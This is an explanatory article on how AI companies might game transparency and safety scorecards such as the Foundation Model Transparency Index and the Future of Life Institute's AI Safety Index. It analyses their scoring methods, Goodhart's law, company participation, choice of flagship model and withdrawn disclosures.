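# How AI developers can game transparency and safety scorecards, and how to design scorecards that resist it

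## What scorecards of AI developers are and what counts as gaming them

A scorecard of AI developers, also called an index, is a published set of scores or grades that compares companies on how much they disclose about their models or on how safely they build and release them. Each index consists of indicators, which are questions that the scorers answer separately, such as whether a developer reports the energy it used to train a model. The written rules for awarding points are called a rubric. The publishers are mostly universities and non-profits, and they cannot make a company answer.

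The best-known index of transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started it in October 2023 to score the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third edition, which has 100 indicators worth a point each: 34 on what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 on the model itself and its tests, and 36 on its distribution and use. The 13 companies scored averaged about 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each.

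The main safety index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven experts gives the letter grades, from A to F. SaferAI, a French non-profit, and AI Lab Watch, a website, have also rated developers' safety practices.

### Who uses the scores

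One aim of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (FMTI; Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) was to encourage developers to share more about how they build and deploy their models. That only works if someone who matters to a developer looks at the score.

Lawmakers and journalists pay attention to scorecards. According to Wan and colleagues, the index's 2023 edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. This is the index team's own account. The Future of Life Institute lists the New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that featured its December 2025 edition.

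The evidence that business customers care about transparency is indirect. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an announcement by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argued that firms need transparency to know whether they can safely build on a commercial model. That gives buyers a reason to care, and the three top scorers of 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. But one company that declined to take part told the FMTI team that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies, so companies that sell to businesses disagree about whether their customers want it.

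The index has had some effect inside companies. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 companies set up internal processes for responding to the FMTI and made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. But in 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, all ranked in the middle of the table. The FMTI team guesses that large companies want to avoid a very low rank and have little reason to aim for a high one. A developer in that position wants enough points to stay off the bottom while disclosing as little as possible.

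### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a government notices that the money supply and inflation move together, and tries to hold down inflation by setting targets for the money supply. People who know that the government will use the figures to control them behave differently, and the link between the money supply and inflation weakens.

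The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a parallel claim about social statistics in the same decade. He argued that the more a number is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. They replied to critics that raising scores on that test was the agreed goal. Any AI developer that meets a rubric to the letter could make the same defence.

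The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which was about the auditing of British universities. Taken literally, it goes too far, because the FMTI was a target in 2024 and companies still published things that nobody outside had known. For a given score, one needs to know how it loses its value and how much it loses.

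Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separated four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They start with a regulator who cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a measure of it, M, and favours everything that scores above some threshold on M. For an index, G is how open or careful a developer really is, and M is its score. The "regulator" might be a customer who buys only from developers that score above 60 points.

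In the *regressional* variant, the measure is the goal plus random error, M = G + noise, so picking the highest scores selects for lucky errors as well as high values of G. If G and the noise are both normally distributed with the same spread, the best estimate for a developer that scores 30 points above average is that its real openness is only 15 points above average. For example, the top company on a scorecard owes part of its lead to scorers happening to ask questions it was ready for. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is also the mildest variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the measure is can lower the estimate accordingly.

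The *extremal* variant occurs when selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a gale. Similarly, longer documentation usually gives readers more information, but if a developer writes 600 pages to address every indicator on a scorecard, readers can no longer find what they need.

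*Causal* failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. If a teacher directly raises a class's marks, nobody has learned more. Similarly, a scorecard team might notice that developers with good internal records give full answers, and so send every company a template with model answers. A full answer would then no longer distinguish the companies that keep good records.

The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with aims of its own. It is often illustrated with a story, possibly apocryphal, from colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a developer might learn that any description of its model's abilities earns the point on a scorecard, and publish the least informative description that qualifies.

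Gaming falls under the adversarial variant, but the other mechanisms can spoil a score even when every company answers in good faith. Developers can also use these mechanisms to game a score. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, an adversarial party makes one of the other failures worse, for instance by pushing a measure to an extreme where it no longer means much.

### Four ways to respond to an indicator

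A developer can earn a point in quite different ways. For example, an indicator might read "Is the training data described?" and its rubric might require only a description. The answers below are invented.

| Response | What the developer does | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Compiles an inventory it never had, and publishes the share of text from each main source, including 9% from its users' chats | A newspaper can check whether its archive is in the data, and users find out about their chats |
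| True but useless disclosure | Writes that the model learned from "a diverse mixture of public, licensed and synthetic data" | Almost nothing, since most rivals could write the same sentence |
| Selective presentation | Devotes four pages to the encyclopaedias and old books that make up 5% of the data, and omits the web crawl that makes up most of the rest | Plenty about a small part, and a wrong idea of the whole |
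| False statement | Writes that it used no customer data, although it did | Something untrue |

All four answers would earn the point under that rubric, but some are harder to catch than others. A scorer can recognize the vague answer, and a stricter rubric will exclude it. To spot the selective answer, a scorer has to know something about what the developer left out. The false answer reads like a true one, and only someone with access to the company's records or a leak can tell them apart.

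The FMTI team itself supplies evidence for only one of the three bad responses, useless disclosure. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions gave points for disclosures "that were not useful". A developer could satisfy an indicator on capabilities by describing its language model as capable of "text generation", because the rubric accepted any clear description of multiple capabilities, even an incomplete one. The 2025 rubric requires developers to list the capabilities for which they specifically optimised the model in the later stages of training. The change is good evidence that the old indicator rewarded empty answers, but not that any developer wrote one in order to exploit it.

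### Why intent is a poor test

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, defines gaming as "reactive subversion", such as hitting the target and missing the point, or letting performance slip where no target applies. It sorts people under a target regime into four groups by motive. "Saints" volunteer their own failures. "Honest triers" neither volunteer their failures nor manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" share the regime's broad aims but game the system when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate data to hide what they do.

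They argue that an outsider who does not know the mix of these types cannot tell what a met target means. By their argument, a developer could get the same good score in four ways. It may be doing well in all areas. It may be doing well on the indicators but badly on everything the index omits. It may have satisfied the wording of the indicators while defeating their purpose, or it may have failed and covered this up.

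The difficulty is worse with AI developers because a vague answer can have so many innocent explanations. Lawyers for a company in copyright litigation may remove details about its training data. Another company may have signed a contract that forbids it to name a supplier, or may never have kept the records. Staff may also lack the time to write a detailed answer. One company that declined to take part in the FMTI in 2025 told the FMTI team that its staff were too busy to prepare a report. Proving that a developer wrote a sentence to earn a point while revealing nothing would require internal emails or a witness, and such evidence rarely becomes public.

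Under a workable test, a higher score counts as gaming, whatever the developer's motive, if outsiders learned nothing they could use and the developer's practice did not change. This will sometimes include a developer that tried honestly but wrote a clumsy paragraph, so "gaming" here describes how the points were gained and does not imply bad faith, which would need separate proof.

"Could use" means that someone can now decide or check something they couldn't before, such as a customer comparing two suppliers or a researcher trying to reproduce a safety test. A false statement fails this test. Selective presentation is harder to judge because outsiders do learn something from it. The sensible way to apply the test is to check whether the disclosure answers the indicator's question. If the question is what the training data was, four pages on 5% of the data don't answer it, however good the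 pages are.

Another borderline case is a company that earns points by gathering facts it had already published elsewhere, which can look like padding. The FMTI's experience suggests the company deserves credit. For the six companies that submitted no report in 2025, the team searched public sources by hand and also used an AI agent to search the same material. Wan and colleagues found that, for an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent turned up information the human searchers had missed. If trained researchers miss that much, a customer will miss more, so a single document that collects the information is useful.

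### Transparency and safety

The two halves of the test correspond to transparency, meaning what a developer discloses, and safety, meaning what it does. Readers of scorecards often confuse the two. The FMTI deliberately measures only disclosure. As Stanford HAI explained at the launch, a company that discloses that it does not pay its workers a living wage, or that customers use its model for something harmful, still gets the point for disclosing it. The reasoning is that regulators need the facts before they can decide what should change. This is a fair argument, but it means that a developer can behave badly and still get a high FMTI score if it is open about what it does.

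Published results show how far transparency and safety ratings can diverge. Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek 32 points, which puts it in the same middle group as Google and OpenAI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade for safety, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind finished just behind Anthropic at the top. The two indices cover different dates and models, so the comparison is rough. IBM has the highest score in the transparency index's history, 95, but is not among the nine companies the institute grades. A customer who mistakes the 95 for a safety rating therefore has no grade from the institute to compare it with.

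A safety index can also end up partly measuring transparency, because it depends heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute works from public documents, benchmark results and a company survey, and it names "relatively strong transparency" among the reasons for Anthropic's first place. A developer that does careful work but publishes little about it will tend to get less credit than it deserves. One that reports an alarming test result earns a point for transparency but may score lower on safety, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. The institute concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for actual practice. Yet among the steps it recommends to DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral for better scores "with relatively modest effort" is to publish a full safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities a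 developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Publishing a framework would give outsiders some information, but it would improve safety only if it changed how the company tests its models or when it holds one back.

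## How the indices turn company documents into scores

The FMTI and the AI Safety Index both rely mainly on documents that the companies wrote themselves. The FMTI team adds up yes-or-no points, while the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, has its experts assign grades. Companies can influence the result at almost every step of both procedures.

### From a question to a point on the FMTI

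The 2025 edition took about a year to produce. The team wrote the indicators between January and March 2025, and outside researchers and an advisory board then reviewed them. Each indicator comes with a question, notes on what counts as a good enough answer, and a sample answer. According to Wan and colleagues, conversations with companies at this stage were one reason the team decided to ask for only the five largest sources of each type of data instead of a full list.

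In late April the team asked 23 companies to take part, and seven agreed to write their own transparency reports, which answer the indicators one by one. They had four weeks, or up to six if they asked for more time. In the reports, the companies could choose their own words and disclose facts they had never released before.

For another six companies, the team wrote the report from company websites, model cards, research papers, code repositories and filings with regulators. A company in this group can influence its draft score only through what it has already published and how easy that is to find. The AI agent that helped with the search missed relevant material on an average of eight indicators per company. It also returned some material that only looked relevant, so the team checked everything it found. Another reason for the manual check is that the agent ran on Claude, which is made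 by Anthropic, one of the six companies.

A developer earns the point for Indicator 21, for example, by disclosing how much computing power it used in the model's final training run. It has to give a figure in suitable units, to at least one significant figure, that covers every stage of training, and describe how it measured or estimated that figure.

In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM estimates that training its Granite 3.0 8B model took 5.66 × 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). IBM multiplied 832,102 hours of processor time by a measured 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per hour to get this figure. The scorers repeated the figure as their justification and gave IBM the point.

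Outsiders can do something with this answer. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Elsewhere in the report, IBM gives 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 5.76 × 10²³

This is within 2% of IBM's own figure. A carelessly calculated figure would probably have failed this check, but the match doesn't prove IBM's figure is true, because IBM supplied all the inputs.

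The FMTI procedure has no step for inspecting IBM's training logs, so the scorers accepted the processor hours without verifying them. They also accepted a figure for Granite 3.0, although IBM's flagship model (the one model the index uses to assess a developer) was the later Granite 3.3. A yes-or-no point gives a company no reason to go beyond the minimum. IBM would have met the same rule by writing "roughly 6 × 10²³ operations, estimated from processor time".

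All indicators count equally, as they did in 2023, according to the index team's reply to a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil. In 2025, only IBM and Writer earned the point for training compute, while all 13 companies earned the points for publishing their terms of use and a log of changes to the model. A company that wants to raise its score with the least effort will therefore start with documents that its lawyers and product teams need anyway.

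The scores fit this pattern. Companies earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 points on data, labour and computing power. They did better on the model itself, with 13.8 of 30, and on distribution and use, with 17.8 of 36. Many of the distribution and use points are for usage policies and other documents written for customers.

### Draft scores and the response phase

Two members of the FMTI team independently scored each of the 1,300 answers from the 13 companies. They agreed on 89.4%, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion.

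This is good agreement, but less impressive than it looks because scorers would often agree by chance. Companies averaged about 31 points at this stage, and two scorers who awarded points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 0.57). The 138 disagreements also come to more than ten per company. Google finished on 41 points, Amazon on 39 and OpenAI on 35, so their order could easily depend on how the scorers settled a few close calls. A gap of two or three points is therefore a poor reason for a customer to choose one supplier over another.

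Every company then received its draft report, with a score and a reason for each indicator, even if it had declined to write a report itself. In the response phase that followed, companies had a week to contest their scores or disclose more, and many went on to exchange emails and hold video meetings with the team. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising from 47 to 66. A few of the changes came from the team making its own standards more consistent, but Wan and colleagues attribute the vast majority to the companies' responses.

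Companies probably have more influence here than at any other step, because they now know which answers failed and why. The phase exists so that they can point out that a scorer misread a document, or publish a fact they had held back. But a company can also reword a vague answer until it just meets the rule. The average gain of 9.71 points doesn't show how much came from new facts and how much from new wording. To find out, a reader would have to compare the draft and final answers.

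After the response phase, the team finalised the scores, sent the reports to the companies for a last check, and published them in December 2025. IBM came first with 95 points, followed by Writer (72), AI21 Labs (66), Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26), Mistral (18), and Midjourney and xAI (14 each). The paper also gives totals of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only 46 and 31 fit its overall average of 40.69. Mistral's 18 is derived from the same average.

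The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. These averages aren't directly comparable because the set of companies changed each time and the team rewrote most of the indicators for 2025.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, and the July 2026 edition is the fourth. It chose the nine companies mainly from a public leaderboard of model capabilities, with at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

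- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the tests
- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, protection of users' privacy, serious incidents and military use
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities
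- Governance and Accountability (4): company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10): openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and lobbying on AI law

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. They used the companies' own publications, news reports and the work of other research groups. In April they also sent each company a survey of 35 questions on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Completing the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, so a company can improve its record slightly just by answering.

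Staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets, with a cell for each company under each indicator. One indicator in Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and its sheet has a row on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's cell summarises ten pages of Claude Opus 4.7's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and risks. The cell lists five kinds of test, including one in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model, and gives Anthropic's reasons for its conclusions. The cell for xAI is shorter and notes that the company did not assign its model a risk level. The cells for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only the words "Not Mentioned".

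A company has a lot of influence over its cell because it writes the document that the staff summarise. An unpublished test won't appear in the cell unless the company reveals it in the survey or a journalist finds out about it.

Reviewers read the evidence on all six Risk Assessment indicators, including this one, and give each company a single letter grade for the domain. The FMTI, by contrast, scores each indicator separately. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. The sheets describe what a company must achieve for each grade, so reviewers don't have to rank the companies against one another. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise.

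The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. It then averages the six domains to get the overall score. This gives a domain with four indicators the same weight as one with ten.

| Company | Overall (score) | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
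|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
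| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The institute gives OpenAI an overall C+ in its text but a C in its table. It also writes that no company exceeds a C− for existential safety, although the best grade in the table is a D+. The table looks more reliable, at least on OpenAI, because all nine of its overall grades are consistent with rounding down to the nearest letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 falls just short of the 2.7 needed for a B−, and OpenAI's 2.28 just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

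Small differences of opinion can therefore change a letter. Suppose four reviewers graded each domain. If one reviewer raised a single OpenAI domain grade by one step, worth at least 0.3, the overall score would rise by about 0.0125 (0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6). Two such changes would have given OpenAI a C+. xAI received a failing grade because its score was 0.05 short of a D−. The scores in brackets are more informative than the letters, but journalists are more likely to report the letters.

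The institute doesn't describe any stage at which companies can see and contest their draft grades. Without one, companies can't raise their scores by contesting them, as they did by almost ten points on the FMTI, but they also have no formal chance to correct a mistake before publication.

### Checklists compared with expert judgement

The main strength of a fixed public checklist is that companies know exactly what to disclose, but this also makes it easy to write answers for the scorers. A developer can earn the point for the FMTI's indicator on payment for licensed data by stating that a contract forbids it to give details. IBM earned this point, and its answer about Webhose, one of its suppliers, matches the sample answer word for word apart from the supplier's name. Both include the phrase "due to contractual terms that prohibit public disclosure".

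The statement may well be true, and the rule explicitly allows it, so this isn't evidence of bad faith. But it shows that companies copy the team's wording. Once they do, a scorer can no longer learn much from the wording of an answer about how carefully the company looked into the question.

Experts can consider how a company behaves as well as what its policy says. Both indices cover the treatment of whistleblowers, for example. The FMTI gives a point for disclosing a policy to protect whistleblowers, however the company treats its staff. The Future of Life Institute's panel found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable. Its main complaint, which a better-written policy would not have addressed, was that Meta had enforced an agreement forbidding criticism of the company and had suppressed dissent in other cases. Meta got a D+ for governance.

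The panel also gave companies only a little credit in that domain for signing international safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had signed such commitments but have no published safety framework, and none of them got more than a D−. A yes-or-no indicator for signing would have given all four full marks.

Companies can also tailor their documents to a panel. The institute publishes the definition of every indicator, and for most companies its report includes a list of recommended improvements. A company could work through that list and describe its tests under the same headings that the staff use in the grading sheets. Its cell in the grading sheet would then be fuller than that of a rival that did the same work but described it badly. The company can't know how much any of this will raise its grade, because each reviewer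 sets their own weights. This makes gaming less attractive, but it also makes the return on honest improvement less certain, since a company may spend money on a practice that the panel turns out not to value.

Expert grades are much harder to reproduce than FMTI scores. Anyone who doubts an FMTI score can check it against the company's answer, the scoring rule and the scorers' reason. The institute publishes its grading sheets but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Outsiders can therefore see the evidence but not how a reviewer turned it into a letter grade, and they can't calculate an agreement rate like the FMTI's 89.4%.

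The reviewers sometimes disagree. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three companies received an F, and a reader who saw only the grade would not know that the panel was divided.

Grades can also depend on a reviewer's position in a scientific dispute. In the Existential Safety domain, one reviewer argued that interpretability research, the study of a model's inner workings, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Many interpretability researchers would presumably disagree, and a different panel might give a better grade to a company that relies on this research. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades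 less consistent. When a company's grade falls from one edition to the next, as OpenAI's did from C+ to C, the cause could be a change at the company, a change on the panel or the two indicators the institute added in 2026.

For these reasons, a checklist is better for finding out whether a particular fact is public, and a panel is better for judging whether a company's practices are any good. Neither can reliably catch a false statement. The institute says it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. But it has an advantage over the FMTI because it also uses evidence that companies don't control. Its reviewers failed xAI on current harms partly because of reports that people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including minors.

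## Choosing what is scored: taking part, picking the model and timing disclosure

Before anyone scores an indicator, a developer decides whether to cooperate with the scorers, often has a say in which model they assess, and controls how much it has published by the time they start.

### Taking part

In 2024, the FMTI team asked 19 companies to submit reports and 14 agreed, according to CIO Dive, a news site for IT managers. In 2025, the team asked 23 and seven agreed, so the share fell from 74% to 30%. All seven had taken part the year before.

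The team scored six of the other companies anyway, which left ten with no score. Of the nine that Wan and colleagues name, Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The other reasons on record are lack of staff time and the view that this kind of transparency does not suit companies that sell to businesses.

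There is some support for that last reason. Some developers told the FMTI team in 2024 that they were much more open with their customers than they could be in public. A company like that might serve its buyers well without filling in a public report. But other developers said they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were, so at least some business customers want this information.

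Refusing to take part hurts some companies more than others. xAI and Midjourney wrote no reports, but the team scored them anyway because it considered them important, and both got 14 points. Microsoft had a score in 2024 but has none for 2025. A customer reading the table therefore sees a low score for Midjourney and none for Microsoft. This gives a company an incentive to refuse if it expects a low score and thinks the team will leave it out, though there is no evidence that Microsoft or anyone else reasoned this way.

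The missing companies probably also make the industry look more open than it is. The 13 scored companies averaged about 41 points. If the ten unscored companies had averaged 25, like the six that the team scored without the companies' help, the average for all 23 would have been about 34.

Companies can also choose which scorecards to take part in. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, did not answer the FMTI's invitation in 2025 but completed the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026.

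### Who writes the report

The seven reports that companies wrote themselves averaged 54 points, and the six that the FMTI team wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. A company can put facts in its report that no outsider could have found. Companies that agree to write a report may also be more open in general.

The evidence that companies' own reports revealed new facts is strongest for data, labour and computing power. For 59% of the indicators in this area, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point, compared with 17% for indicators on the model and 22% for those on distribution and use. This gap is plausible because outsiders are unlikely to find details such as a company's internal organisation chart on its website. But IBM earned every point in this area, so the 59% includes any indicator that IBM alone satisfied, and this one unusually open company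 may account for a good part of the figure.

To test the other explanation, the team looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something to the public, such as its terms of use or the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and not by writing a report. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points. The others averaged 3.5, which is 24% lower, while their total scores were 54% lower. As a rough estimate, general openness explains a bit less than half of the gap in total scores.

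However, all 13 companies earned two of the six points, for terms of use and a change log, so these points don't help show which companies are more open. Without them, the averages are 2.6 and 1.5 out of four, a difference of 42%. General openness would then explain almost four-fifths of the gap. Neither estimate is reliable with 13 companies and four indicators. Both explanations are probably right, but it's unclear which matters more.

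Anthropic's result suggests that a company with plenty of published material can decline to write its own report and lose few points. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but let the FMTI team write it in 2025, though its staff discussed the draft extensively with the team. Its score fell by only five points, to 46, still higher than the scores of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote their own reports. Mistral also stopped writing its own report, and its score fell from 55 to 18. Customers should therefore be careful when they compare scores based on companies' own reports with scores based on the team's, because part of the difference may only reflect which companies were willing to write a report.

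### Picking the model

Companies that wrote reports for the FMTI chose their flagship model in consultation with the index's team, which asked them to consider the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its impact on society. These criteria can conflict, because a company's most capable model may have few users while most of its customers use an older, cheaper one. The company can then argue for whichever model it has documented best.

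Scoring a developer on its flagship model can leave out the risks of its other models. OpenAI's flagship for 2025 was o3, which has a system card, and OpenAI earned the point for publishing risk tests at the model's release. In April 2025, the month it released o3, OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. o3 was the more capable of the two and a reasonable choice of flagship, but a business that built its product on GPT-4.1 learned nothing about that model's risks from OpenAI's point.

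In the 2024 edition, the team scored Microsoft on Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, although Microsoft's best-known AI products ran on OpenAI's models. Phi-2 was Microsoft's own work, and OpenAI had a separate score. Still, a Microsoft customer could easily have thought Microsoft's score applied to products that didn't use Phi-2.

Suppose a developer's flagship model would score 70 and its several other models would each score 20. If the flagship handles 10% of customers' requests, the developer can advertise a score of 70 even though the average score across all requests is 25 (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 20).

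A change of flagship also makes it harder to compare one year with the next. Mistral's flagship in 2024 was Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 the team chose Medium 3, a closed model. Mistral lost all 15 of its points on data, labour and computing power, and 37 points overall. Wan and colleagues treat this as a real retreat, because the company had changed how it releases its most important models. But readers can't tell from the two totals alone how much of the fall came from the new flagship and how much from the new indicators.

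The Future of Life Institute has a similar problem. Its 2026 report opens by citing Mythos, an Anthropic system that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, as evidence that AI had reached a turning point. Yet the grading sheets list Anthropic under a different model, Claude Opus 4.7. They list DeepSeek under V3.2 because DeepSeek released V4 after the institute had selected its companies. A grade can thus miss a company's most dangerous or newest model even when the scorers act in good faith. Neither case suggests that a company manipulated the choice.

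### Late documents and withdrawn disclosures

A system card is most useful on the day a model comes out, when customers are deciding whether to use it and researchers are starting to test it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying the first release was experimental. Google, like OpenAI with GPT-4.1, justified the missing document with a label it had chosen itself. According to Wan and colleagues, Meta released no technical report for its flagship, Llama 4.

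The FMTI partly addresses late disclosure by giving its risk evaluation point only to companies that test a model before release and publish the results at the same time as the model. In 2025, four of the 13 companies earned the point: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. By contrast, twelve published tests of what their models could do. The FMTI team points out that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas evidence of risk could help someone sue the company. But a company that publishes three weeks late scores no better on this point than one that never publishes, so once a company has missed the date, the point gives it no further reason to publish.

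Timing was still a problem in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that external testers finished checking OpenAI's model only after OpenAI's staff had been using it widely for some time. Meta has promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, but the institute found none for Muse Spark, the Meta model in its grading sheets.

Companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. The comparisons below come from Wan and colleagues.

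| Company and subject | 2024 answer | 2025 answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, data size | 1.2 trillion tokens | None |
| AI21 Labs, training compute | 6.00 × 10²³ operations | None |
| OpenAI, compute provider | Microsoft Azure | None |
| Amazon, handling of new versions | Promised to notify customers and give them time to switch | Said that it does not publish its protocol |
| Meta, training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |

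"Withdrawn" is slightly misleading here, because the companies released new models and disclosed less about them, rather than deleting their old answers. AI21 Labs, for example, also stopped reporting energy use and carbon emissions, and instead described the sustainability programmes of the firms that supply its computing power. Readers can't work out the new model's environmental impact from that description.

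Google justifies withholding its compute figures by arguing that competitors could combine them with other details to work out its methods. That's plausible for a company competing to build the best model. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators, so it's hard to judge whether the reason applies to each. Neither argument does much to explain why OpenAI would stop naming its compute provider.

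The comparisons of individual answers are much better evidence of withdrawals than total scores are. The team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged for 2025, so a company's total could fall without the company becoming more secretive. A total could also hold up while the company withdrew information. AI21 Labs came third in 2025 despite everything it stopped disclosing, and Amazon's total fell by only two points.

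Withdrawing information normally lowers a company's score, so it isn't gaming in itself. It would be gaming if a company disclosed a lot for one edition, then stopped and kept advertising the old score. No case in the table shows this.

### Staying off the bottom

Based on the middling scores of the five Frontier Model Forum members, the FMTI team theorizes that large companies only want to avoid a very low rank. Two of those members, OpenAI and Anthropic, also got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, while two companies with their totals would match on about 51 by chance.

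Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' answers, and the rest of the data doesn't suggest it either. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, matched each other on 88 indicators, while Meta, which is a member, matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and face similar lawsuits, so they could easily reach the same decisions separately.

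The theory about avoiding last place is harder to assess, because a simpler explanation also fits the scores. Forum members did much worse than the other companies on data, labour and computing power, and slightly better on distribution and use. Large companies have staff who write usage and privacy policies, and they have a lot to lose if they reveal training data during a copyright case. Such a company would end up in the middle of the table even if nobody there had thought about its rank.

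The FMTI team could use its existing data to test its theory that companies care mainly about staying off the bottom. If it is right, companies with the lowest draft scores should have worked hardest to gain points in the response phase, and those safely in the middle should have done little. The final scores already show that a low rank doesn't worry every company, since xAI and Midjourney tied for last place.

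### Points for taking part or agreeing

Half of the ten Information Sharing indicators in the AI Safety Index record whether a company has joined, signed or answered something. Two of them concern the Future of Life Institute's own work. They record whether the company completed the institute's survey and whether it has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

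There's a good case for rewarding companies that answer the survey, because the institute publishes their full answers and outsiders learn from them. OpenAI disclosed in its answers that it has no written requirement to notify any external body about incidents. Meta and Google DeepMind used the survey to share details of whistleblowing policies they had not published. The institute's press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called the participation of five leading companies "a win for transparency".

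The indicator records only whether a company replied, so a company that gave 35 evasive answers would still count as having completed the survey. Staff already add useful answers to the evidence on testing, governance and other subjects, so rewarding the reply as well counts the same cooperation twice. The publisher is also marking companies down for not cooperating with it, which will look self-interested even if the survey is excellent.

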